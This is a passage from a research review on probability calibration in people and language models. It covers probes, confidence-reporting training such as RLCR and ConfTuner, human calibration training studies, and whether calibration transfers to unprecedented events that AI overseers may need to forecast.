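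The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. But both measures had an AUROC of 76%, so the probe was no better at separating correct forecasts from incorrect ones.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had fitted it to known outcomes but left the model's stated confidence uncorrected. Applying Platt scaling to the stated confidence might have closed much of the gap. In a separate test on mathematics, they did correct the stated confidence of a model trained to report it, and its calibration error was slightly lower than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143). Their result for another model, GLM-4.5-Air, is stronger evidence of unreported knowledge,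 because the probe had an AUROC of 78%, compared with 69% for stated confidence, and no correction that keeps answers in the same order could produce that improvement.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested the forecasting model and its probe on questions from sources outside the training data.

| Source of questions | Probe's calibration error | Stated confidence's calibration error |
|---|---|---|
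| Same collection as the training data | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe did better each time, but its error on the Al Jazeera questions was three times its error on the familiar collection. Stated confidence also lost most of its discrimination on those questions, with an AUROC of 59%. Some of the new question sets came without the news articles the model usually receives, so the change of source may not explain the whole decline. Still, moving from one collection of ordinary news questions to another was enough to make a well-calibrated probe unreliable, and nobody could have predicted the size of the error from the familiar collection alone.

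In the same study, the model was right 86–94% of the time when the articles in its prompt contained the answer, but only 26–33% of the time when they didn't. When a larger version of the model answered without reasoning first and was wrong, the right answer was usually missing from its candidates. Letting it reason at length improved accuracy by only about two percentage points. An event that nobody has thought of won't be named in any article, and these results give little reason to expect a model to come up with it by reasoning for longer.

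The model's written reasoning did not reliably show what a forecast depended on. In 23% of the cases where removing one article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

### Questions that join two fields

*Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (Sahoo, 2026) describes an attempt to get a model to state what it doesn't know. The model writes a "certificate" with four parts: the missing link between two fields, the concepts needed to answer the question, a search query that might help, and a number from 0 to 1 for its confidence that it is ignorant. Sahoo had a 14-billion-parameter model combine pairs of questions from seven fields, such as medicine and economics, into 7,347 new ones, then trained the same model to write certificates and tested it on 735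 held-out questions.

The paper reports results on the format and wording of the model's output, but not on calibration. The model used the required format 99.5% of the time and nearly always listed at least four concepts. On 100 of the questions, Sahoo compared the wording of the output with a reference list of concepts. The trained model's overlap score was only slightly higher than the untrained model's (0.0436 versus 0.0421), and it scored higher on just 27% of the questions. Sahoo did not compare the confidence-of-ignorance figure with whether the model could answer the question. The paper calls the questions "unknown unknowns" but reports no check that the model was unable to answer them.

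A separate classifier was meant to recognise these questions by how much the model's answers changed when the wording changed. It sorted questions into three types with 44.9% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This is very weak evidence that a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge. A certificate may still be useful, because an overseer could look up a missing concept that the model had named. But it can't cover unknown unknowns, because the model can't name gaps it fails to notice.

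### Questions without a defensible answer

The "Knightian" item set in Bogdan's *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) goes furthest beyond familiar questions. Its 79 items include forecasts without an obvious base rate, questions about invented things, ethical dilemmas and games against opponents of unknown type. One forecast asks which two of six powers will be first to sign a binding AI safety treaty by the end of 2032, if any do. Another item asks about the "Drelvian-Lindner interferometer", an instrument Bogdan made up.

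The main experiment used 31 of the Knightian items, including 20 forecasts, as well as 14 ordinary questions for comparison. Seven models answered each question five times under each of five instructions about how long to reason, giving 7,875 responses. Each Knightian item included the option "cannot be determined", which Bogdan counted as the only correct answer.

Models chose it 77% of the time when they answered directly and 62% of the time when told to reason for as long as they liked. Accuracy on the ordinary questions hardly changed. Bogdan had registered the prediction in advance. The overall effect was clear, but it was weaker in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o than in the mid-sized models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

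This completed experiment has a fairly large sample, but it measures how often models decline to answer, not whether their probabilities are right. Bogdan originally planned to measure calibration error, but he did not ask the models for their confidence in the main experiment. His choice of items also affects the 77% figure. He kept items on which models disagreed or mostly answered "cannot be determined", and two of the screening models were also in the main experiment.

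The scoring seems right for the item about the invented instrument but not for the forecasts. One forecast item asks whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030. Nobody can determine the answer now, but the question will have one, and a forecaster can reasonably give a probability. A model that reasons from "cannot be determined" to "no" may be inventing a fact or making a sensible guess. Asking the same models for probabilities and scoring their answers in 2030 would show whether longer reasoning made the probabilities worse.

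### New to the model but not to the world

Most of these tests used questions that were new to the model, but somebody already knew the answer or a computer could check it in minutes. Sarfati and colleagues used real future events, but many were ordinary, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing or which stadium would host a football match. A doctor or a search engine may be able to supply a medical fact that a model doesn't know, but the most useful evidence about an unprecedented accident may not exist anywhere before it happens.

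The results would extend to unprecedented events only if a model recognised that such an event is unfamiliar and lowered its confidence enough. The models in *Blind Spots* partly did this for harder tasks. But an unprecedented event may not look unfamiliar. For example, a new AI agent might produce logs much like its predecessor's until it does something its predecessor could not do.

The errors would also have to stay similar in size and direction. Suppose a model is right 45% of the time when it states 80% confidence about programming tasks. An overseer could replace its 80% with 45% for a new kind of event only by assuming that the same error applies there. Even the direction of the error is uncertain. A model that overestimates its own work may be too confident that a safeguard it wrote will hold, and so underestimate the chance of an accident. If it overestimates what AI can do in general,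 it may exaggerate the chance that someone could use AI to build a weapon.

The success rates in these tests mostly lie between about 20% and 90%, but an overseer may need to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. As with Platt scaling, a correction fitted to these success rates would have no outcomes to support it at such low probabilities.

Researchers could test some of these assumptions by holding back whole kinds of event instead of individual questions. They could fit a correction on forecasts about elections, epidemics and financial crises, test it on industrial accidents, then repeat this with a different kind held back each time. With models trained only on older text, they could include events that were new to the world at the time. The variation in error between kinds would give some idea of how wrong a model could be about another new kind. But the sample size for this estimate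 would be the number of kinds, perhaps a few dozen, even if the researchers asked thousands of questions about each.

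## Calibration training in people

People can become better calibrated within a few hours by practising on questions with known answers. In the usual exercise, they state the probability that each of their answers is right. After a batch of questions, they find out how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who was right on 65% of the answers they called 80% certain can say 65% the next time they feel that sure. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to decision-making, compares calibration to physical fitness because people can build it through habit and feedback. For overseers, the important question is whether the improvement transfers to questions unlike those used in training.

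### The first training experiments

In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. Each question had two possible answers, so someone who was only guessing should have said 50%. After each session, participants saw graphs of their own calibration and discussed them with an experimenter. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that the 12 participants' average overconfidence on questions of similar difficulty fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0. Almost all the improvement came by the second session, after one round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result.

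The gain carried over modestly to several related tasks. One was answering questions with four possible answers, according to a later review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips. The gain didn't carry over to telling European from American handwriting or to giving ranges for unknown quantities. The handwriting task had two possible answers, as the training task did, so a familiar format wasn't enough for the gain to carry over.

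### Better self-knowledge or just lower numbers

People can correct their overconfidence on one set of questions by lowering all their confidence ratings, without getting any better at judging how much they know. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) warned in *Categorical Confidence* that this could backfire. Someone who learns to subtract 15 percentage points on hard questions may be underconfident on easy ones if they subtract the same amount there.

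Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, retested 15 of the people they had trained 3 to 12 months earlier. They compared this group with 12 untrained people and 8 specialists who had read the research on overconfidence. The specialists included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Each of the 500 questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther away, or which of two events happened first. A question counted as easy if the two numbers being compared, such as populations, were far apart.

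| Group | Correct | Average confidence | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | 74% | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Specialists | 75% | 68% | 0.60 |

Sensitivity here is the drop in confidence from easy to hard questions, divided by the drop in accuracy. The ideal is 1. At a sensitivity of 0.30, a person whose accuracy drops by 20 points lowers their confidence by only 6 points.

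The trained group had the best calibration overall. Untrained people claimed certainty for 22% of their answers and got 15% of those wrong, while trained people claimed it for 10% and got 4% of those wrong. But training had not made people more sensitive to difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff admit that the trained group may have done well only because the test happened to be about as hard as the questions they had trained on. If so, their calibration could be poor on a new kind of event that is much harder to predict.

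The specialists knew that people tend to be overconfident, and all eight overcorrected and became underconfident. They were more sensitive to difficulty than the other groups, but this may not be because they had studied calibration, since they also knew more of the answers.

Making people think of reasons they might be wrong can also reduce overconfidence. When Koriat and colleagues had 68 people list reasons for and against each answer before choosing, average overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. In a second experiment, writing down one reason against the chosen answer reduced overconfidence from 7.4 points to 5.2, while writing down one reason in favour made almost no difference.

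This method needs no feedback, so an overseer can use it when there are no past outcomes. However, Fischhoff and colleagues suspected that people might take the request for opposing reasons as a hint to lower their numbers. They tried a method without such a hint, in which people sorted questions into piles by confidence and then gave each pile a probability. These people were still overconfident by 11 to 14 points, about as much as people who had not sorted.

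### Learning about the subject

Learning more about a subject can make people more accurate without making them better calibrated. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. Next, 29 saw a graph of their own calibration and received advice on improving it, 30 heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and 25 received no training. All the students then judged 100 new slides.

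| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Correct, hard slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 56% → 58% |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 57% → 71% |
| None | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 58% → 60% |

*Overconfidence in percentage points, before and after training; negative figures mean underconfidence.*

The lecture improved discrimination but made students more overconfident about the easy slides, even though they got more of them right. Stone and Opel think the lecture's neat rules led students to believe they had learned more than they had. A safety team could make the same mistake after a clear briefing on how a new AI system works.

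Feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Compared with no training, its benefit was only just statistically significant on the hard slides and not significant on the easy ones. It worked mainly by discouraging students from saying 0% or 100%, and on the easy slides it left them slightly underconfident. The experiment covered only one subject area, so it doesn't test whether the training transfers to others.

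### From general knowledge to engineering

*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested transfer directly with 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum engineering school. For each question, participants gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. After a general-knowledge test, 25 of them received a report on their calibration with advice on improving it. Everyone then took a second general-knowledge test and one on petroleum engineering, with questions such as how many times stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal.

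The trained group's ranges contained the answer 42% of the time before training, about 60% afterwards, and 50% on the engineering questions. The untrained group did just as well on the engineering questions, which suggests that the gain from training didn't transfer, though the groups were too small to rule out some transfer. The trained group's increase from 42% to 50% is weaker evidence that about half of the gain transferred, because it doesn't allow for differences between the tests.

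Babadimas and colleagues suspect that the students didn't realise the lesson also applied to engineering. Trainers could easily remind people of this, but the experiment didn't test whether a reminder helps. More worryingly, the 31 participants who had already taken a course that taught calibration were no better calibrated than the others at the start.

Earlier experiments also found partial transfer. Babadimas and colleagues cite one from 1999 in which training on general knowledge reduced overconfidence about eyewitness memories but did not improve a broader measure of calibration.

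Some companies have had more success, though in less controlled conditions. Geologists at Shell used to give a 40% chance of oil to sites that produced it less than 20% of the time. The company had them make estimates from old files and then told them what the drilling had found. After this training, about 30% of the sites they gave a 30% chance produced oil. The geologists were practicing the same kind of estimate they made at work, so they had little need to transfer the skill to a new task.

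In 1997, the consultant Douglas Hubbard gave calibration training to 16 technology analysts. They then judged 20 predictions about their industry for the next few months, such as whether Intel would release a certain chip by June. The analysts were well calibrated, while 16 untrained clients were very overconfident. But Hubbard did not assign people to the groups at random, so the analysts may have been better calibrated before the training.

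### An hour of training in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project produced stronger evidence by randomly assigning volunteers to receive training or not. The training took no more than an hour and taught people to start from base rates, average independent estimates, revise their forecasts in proportion to new evidence, use statistical models and watch for common biases. It also explained the difference between calibration and discrimination.

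| Tournament | Trained | Untrained | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

A 10% improvement would lower a Brier score of 0.20 to 0.18. That is a good result for an hour's work, and the gain was statistically significant every year. In the first year, another 113 people took a lesson on thinking through scenarios instead and improved by 11%. These results cover only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so they may not apply to less committed forecasters.

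Practice seems to have helped too. In most years, people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. In the first and third years, making more forecasts statistically explained part of the benefit of training. But people chose how often to update, and those who updated most may have been better forecasters anyway. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself make people significantly more accurate.

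In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles from the lesson they had used. Forecasts based on comparisons with past cases were more accurate than those based on none of the principles. This is only a correlation, but it fits the lesson's emphasis on base rates. It also suggests the training may help less when there are no close past cases.

The questions were new each year, so the forecasters had learned something more general than the answers to a practice set. But the questions were always about politics and economics over the following months, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same training would improve forecasts about a new technology.

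### Weighting experts by their calibration

An organisation can test experts instead of training them, and give more weight to those who do well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed the best-known way of doing this. Experts answer the questions of interest along with "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each unknown quantity, they give three estimates: a low one that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle one that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high one that has a 5% chance of being too low.

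If a calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about one true value should be below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. Fiona's counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1, and George's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get counts at least this far from the expected ones. Fiona scores about 0.97 and George about 0.0001.

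Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how informative their ranges are, since very wide ranges are easy to get right but not much use. Unless George's ranges are vastly more informative than Fiona's, her forecasts will get almost all the weight.

The questions that matter often take too long to resolve, so researchers usually check the method by holding back some of the seed questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with data from 33 studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test the combined forecasts. On a score that rewards both calibration and informative ranges, the weighted forecasts beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33. The simple average was better calibrated, but the weighted forecasts scored higher because they were much more informative.

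How well experts answer some questions can therefore help organisers choose whom to trust on other questions in the same field. To use this method for an unprecedented AI accident, organisers would need seed questions that call for similar judgement. They could ask about the results of forthcoming safety tests, for example, but they would have to assume that experts who predict test results well also predict accidents well.

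### Correcting forecasts afterwards

People who use forecasts can also correct them without involving the forecasters. They commonly use Platt scaling with b set to 0 and fit the remaining parameter, a, to past outcomes. A value of a below 1 makes forecasts less extreme. For example, a = 0.5 turns 90% into 75%.

Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, extended this method to forecasts that divide probability among several ranges, such as inflation between 1% and 1.5%. They applied it to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. To imitate real use, they adjusted each round of forecasts using a correction fitted to an earlier round whose outcomes were already known.

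| Forecast for | Inflation | Economic growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

*Average score before and after correction, on a version of the Brier score for ordered ranges; lower is better.*

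The correction improved forecasts for the current year by about a third but worsened all except one of the longer-range averages. One likely reason is that a correction for five-year forecasts has to come from forecasts made at least five years earlier, and the economy may have changed since then. Han and Budescu warn that old corrections can become obsolete.

A correction based on one field can likewise make forecasts in another worse. Suppose forecasters were overconfident by 10 points in their old field, so their employer subtracts 10 points from their confidence in a new one. If they are overconfident by 8 points in the new field, the correction leaves them underconfident by only 2. But if they are overconfident by 3 points, it leaves them underconfident by 7, a larger error than before. The correction reduces the error only if they are overconfident by more than 5 points in the new field,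 half the size of the correction.

A correction can even move forecasts in the wrong direction. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, lowering every forecast of rapid progress would have improved the forecasts about climate technology but worsened those about AI.

### What could carry over to unprecedented events

No published study appears to have tested whether calibration training improves forecasts of unprecedented events. Some of what people learn could plausibly help, such as what probabilities mean and that they are wrong more often than they expect when they feel certain. The habit of looking for a base rate should also help when there is a reasonable reference class.

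Training on one subject can't teach people how predictable another subject is. Someone who usually gets about 65% of trivia questions right can learn to be about 65% confident on average, but they can't learn from trivia whether they will be right 55% or 90% of the time on questions about a new AI system. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's retest, trained people adjusted their confidence too little even when the difficulty of trivia questions changed.

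General humility could also be a problem when the right probability is very low. In two-answer quizzes, people learn to avoid extreme numbers because they are often wrong when they feel certain. An overseer who applied that lesson to a risk estimate of 0.1% might raise it to 5%. The new estimate would be fifty times too high if the first was right, but a valuable correction if the true risk was 5%. The quizzes provide no evidence about which is more likely.

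Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". Given the Good Judgment Project's results, this seems too pessimistic for forecasters who will face many more questions of the same kind. Their view is more reasonable for an overseer judging new risks that share a cause, as in the earlier example of 20 harms.

The Good Judgment Project's records could be used for a first test of whether training also helps people forecast less familiar events. Researchers could pick out the questions that had no close past cases, as for ForecastBench, and compare trained and untrained forecasters on those alone. There may be too few such questions for a clear answer. A new experiment could instead randomly assign AI evaluators to receive training or not, then ask both groups to forecast many first-time events, such as which new abilities the next models will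 show.

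## Calibration training in language models

A language model can practise on far more questions than a person can. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers answered 2,200 questions in all. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 30,000 mathematics problems, with several attempts at each. Training on this scale can make a model's confidence much more accurate on similar questions, and often on quite different ones. But nearly all the evidence comes from questions whose answers people already knew.

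Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration gets worse under distribution shift, when a model receives data unlike its training data. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They couldn't know the right confidence for each question, so they used the model's average accuracy on each type of question, as Dai, Teehan and colleagues explain in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). The model stayed moderately calibrated on new types of arithmetic, so the training partly transferred.

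### Rescaling on held-out questions

The simplest method corrects the model's confidence scores after training, without changing the model. Engineers ask it questions kept out of its training, record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right, and use these records to fit the two parameters of Platt scaling. This can reduce overconfidence, but it can't improve discrimination, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

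Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, extend the method to confidence expressed in words. In the version that worked best, they ask the model each question 20 times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and base the model's confidence on the share in the largest group. They correct this figure with Platt scaling, fitted to the first 30% of each question set. They then look up phrases that match the corrected figure, such as "probably", and a language model rewrites the answer to include them. On the remaining 70% of the questions, calibration error fell by 45–59%, depending on the question set. Three small language models, checked against human ratings, judged how confident the wording sounded.

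### Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence

Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training on a particular task. In Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), *ConfTuner*, the model answers a question and then writes a whole number from 0 to 100 as its confidence. Just before it writes, it has a probability of producing each of the 101 numbers. The training minimises a penalty that the researchers call the tokenised Brier score:

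penalty = sum over i of qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

where qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing 90 and a 40% chance of writing 50. If its answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586, and training makes 90 less likely.

As with the ordinary Brier score, the model gets the lowest average penalty by reporting its actual chance of being right, here rounded to the nearest whole percent, such as 67 for a two-in-three chance. Nobody has to supply the ideal confidence for each question, because the right and wrong answers average out to it.

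But a scale of whole percentages is too coarse for rare errors. A model with a 99.7% chance of being right should write 100 under this rule, so an overseer couldn't tell a 0.3% risk of error from no risk.

### Reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that earned higher rewards. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, nothing discourages the model from claiming certainty. When Finlay and colleagues trained the smaller of their two models this way on mathematics, its expected calibration error on graduate-level science questions rose from 0.42 to 0.61.

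The RLCR training method adds a Brier score to the reward. A model that states confidence q gets a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 70% confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
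| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

As with any proper score, the model earns the most on average by stating its honest confidence. It also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because an answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average when the model states its confidence honestly. A reward based only on the gap between confidence and outcome would lack this second incentive, so a model could earn the maximum by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

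Finlay and colleagues train language models to state their confidence twice, once before they start reasoning and once after they have answered. If a model gets six of eight attempts at a problem right, the target for the first figure is 75% on every attempt, because the outcome of that attempt is not yet settled. The target for the second is 100% on the six correct attempts and 0% on the other two. On new mathematics problems, this training reduced calibration error from 0.208 to 0.028 in the smaller model and from 0.137 to 0.022 in the larger one. These results slightly overstate the improvement, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which stage of training to report.

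### Training a separate network

Rewarding calibration can make a model worse at its main task. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that RLCR left a model 9.9 percentage points less accurate on mathematics than training for accuracy alone, and a related method left it 5.0 points less accurate. Finlay and colleagues' models lost only one or two points, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

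Ni and colleagues' own method, CoCal, leaves the model's training unchanged. As the model trains on mathematics, they record its activations and whether each answer was right. They then train a small separate network on these records, which include the model's early failures as well as its later successes, to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. The network's calibration error on mathematics was 0.103, compared with 0.120 for a similar network trained only on answers from the finished model.

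*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTCal, a similar network for conversations in which a user disputes the answer. After one objection, such as "Are you certain about that?", a Llama model's calibration error on trivia rose from 0.06 to 0.26. This error was based on the probability the model gave to its own words, not its stated confidence. With MTCal, the error after the objection was 0.02. Without such a correction, an overseer who challenges a model's answer may get a new answer that is less likely to be right but is given with more confidence.

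All these estimates require a finished answer. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tries to predict success before the model answers, which takes less than half as much compute. Kale trains one probe on activations recorded after the answer, then trains a second to reproduce the first probe's estimates from activations recorded before the answer.

### Transfer between sets of questions

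The table lists tests of transfer roughly in order of how much the test questions differ from those used in training.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Error without the method | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Trivia | Science quizzes and web searches | no figures | almost as low as after training on the same set |
| Kale | One subject | New question set, same subject | 0.306 | 0.273 |
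| Yeh and colleagues | One of three question sets | Each of the other two | no figures | 30–62% lower |
| Li and colleagues | Multi-step factual questions | Trivia | 0.190 | 0.039 |
| Li and colleagues | Multi-step factual questions | School mathematics | 0.190 | 0.128 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Mathematics | Graduate-level science | 0.419 | 0.093 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Mathematics | Trivia | 0.276 | 0.082 |
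| Finlay and colleagues | Mathematics | Hard factual questions | 0.720 | 0.296 |
| Ni and colleagues | Mathematics | Factual questions | 0.612 | 0.104 |
| Kale | One subject | A different subject | 0.601 | 0.561 |

*Expected calibration error; lower is better. Kale's comparison is with a probe trained directly on right and wrong answers, and the others' is with the model's uncorrected confidence. Li and colleagues' figures are for Llama, and Finlay and colleagues' are for their smaller model.*

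Calibration training mostly transfers to similar questions, though it can be less accurate on them. Kale's method had an average error of 0.186 on the question set used in training and 0.273 on a new set in the same subject.

A correction fitted to a different question set can work better than one fitted to the same set. Yeh and colleagues found that a correction fitted to questions about common misconceptions reduced the error on academic multiple-choice questions by 62%, while one fitted to the multiple-choice questions reduced it by only 50%. Their explanation is that the models' bias on some sets is too weak to fit a reliable correction, while a set with a stronger bias produces a more decisive one. A correction from another set helps only if the biases on both sets are in the same direction.

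The results also depend on the model. ConfTuner's training reduced Llama's error on trivia from 0.190 to 0.039, but Qwen's only from 0.430 to 0.355. On school mathematics, Qwen's error stayed at 0.13.

Training on mathematics improved the calibration of both of Finlay and colleagues' models on graduate-level science questions. The smaller model seems mainly to have learned to state lower confidence. Its calibration error fell by more than three quarters, but its AUROC stayed at 58%, so it was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The larger model's calibration error fell from 0.248 to 0.025, and its AUROC rose from 63% to 73%.

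Both models were still badly overconfident on the hard factual questions, with errors of 0.296 and 0.399. They got only about 5% of these questions right. Like the people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested, they didn't lower their confidence enough when the questions became much harder.

An overseer who compares calibration methods only on familiar questions may not learn which one will transfer better. CoCal and RLCR had almost the same calibration error on mathematics, at 0.103 and 0.105, but on factual questions CoCal's error was 0.104 and RLCR's was 0.354. Finlay and colleagues found a similar pattern when they swapped the targets for their model's two confidence figures. The smaller model's error on mathematics hardly changed, going from 0.028 to 0.024, but its error on the hard factual questions rose from 0.296 to 0.529.

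The clearest failure came when Kale trained on facts, logic or mathematics and tested on another of the three, using seven different amounts of training data. The new method beat the simpler probe at three of the seven amounts and lost at the other four, and both did very poorly. Because Kale had selected the questions so that models got between 35% and 65% of them right, stating 50% confidence every time would have given an error of at most about 0.15.

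CoCal may have transferred better because it had much more information to learn from. Its network was trained on repeated attempts at about 40,000 problems and used activations from the finished answer, while Kale's probes were trained on at most 500 examples and used only the question. Nobody has tested which difference matters. Even CoCal's discrimination fell, from an AUROC of 90% on mathematics to 73% on facts for its best version.

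Most of these models started out overconfident on both the training and the test questions, so just lowering every confidence estimate would have transferred well. The same change would have worsened the calibration of Alur and colleagues' forecasting agents, which were underconfident. A harder test would include questions on which the model starts out underconfident.

### Learning from real forecasts

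Training on forecasts is harder than training on quizzes because a good forecast often scores worse than a bad one. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens. The 70% forecast is better only on average, by 0.04, so a model needs many outcomes to learn from the difference.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this noise as one of the main obstacles, made worse by the shortage of similar events. A model also can't practise forecasting events it has already read about. And since guessing gets many yes-or-no questions right, training can reinforce bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

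*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used news reports to produce questions whose answers are harder to guess. One language model wrote up to three questions about each of about 248,000 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. Each question came with background, rules for resolving it and a short answer, usually a name or a place. A second model discarded unclear questions, chose the best one from each article and removed clues to the answer. Before that last step, more than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer itself. Training on questions with such clues left in made the model worse at forecasting.

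They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the remaining 52,000 questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. With each question, they gave the model up to five passages from news published at least a month before the outcome. They first tried the same reward as RLCR, but it barely favors guessing on a hard question over saying "Unknown" with no confidence. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1² = 0.01 on average, and "Unknown" earns zero. The model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for each right answer raised the average reward for such a guess to 0.11 and cut "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still earns the most on average by stating its confidence honestly.

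Chandak and colleagues tested the final model on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. The training also improved calibration outside forecasting, on short factual questions, graduate-level science and a broad academic test, although they show these gains only in a graph. This is further evidence of transfer between very different tasks.

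Training transferred less well between open-ended and yes-or-no questions. In a smaller experiment, training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and training only on yes-or-no questions barely improved forecasts on open-ended ones.

Chandak and colleagues also checked the consistency of forecasts up to 2028. In the main text, they report that violations fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but their detailed results show drops of 15% and 4%. Forecasts of an event and its opposite became less consistent with each other.

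The researchers hope that open-ended questions will help models predict "unknown unknowns", but their examples don't really test this. A question about who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025 reveals that Ukraine is about to get one. Another, about which company the US government will buy a stake in, reveals that the government will buy a stake, a possibility that someone looking ahead would first have had to think of. Paleka and colleagues warned about this problem with questions written from news reports.

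Dai and colleagues add a different source of information: how much human forecasters disagree. Suppose two events each have an average forecast of 60%. Nearly all the forecasts for one fall between 55% and 65%, while forecasts for the other range from 20% to 95%. Training on outcomes alone can't teach a model this difference, because the penalty depends only on the average.

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model that takes a question and another model's forecast and outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. The researchers train the mean of this distribution, which serves as the corrected forecast, on question outcomes. They train its shape on the spread of people's forecasts on Metaculus or, for questions from the prediction market Polymarket, on changes in price over time.

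The calibrator was trained on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. It was generally more accurate and better calibrated than standard corrections and than models trained specifically to forecast. Wider ranges also predicted larger errors more reliably than the original model's stated confidence did. An overseer could use the calibrator on a question that nobody else has forecast, because it needs human forecasts only during training. But it would estimate how much people would disagree, which can be low even when they are wrong.

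### From known answers to new events

On questions with known answers, calibration mostly means recognising what one knows. Dai and colleagues point out that mathematics problems involve no chance, so a perfect system would get every one right with 100% confidence. Even a perfect forecaster, however, would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. A network that detects unreliable arithmetic from a model's activations may be unable to distinguish a close election from a one-sided one.

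The question sets may also be more alike than their subjects suggest. Four of these studies use the same trivia collection for training or testing. If researchers keep refining their methods on a few popular collections, those methods will look more general than they are.

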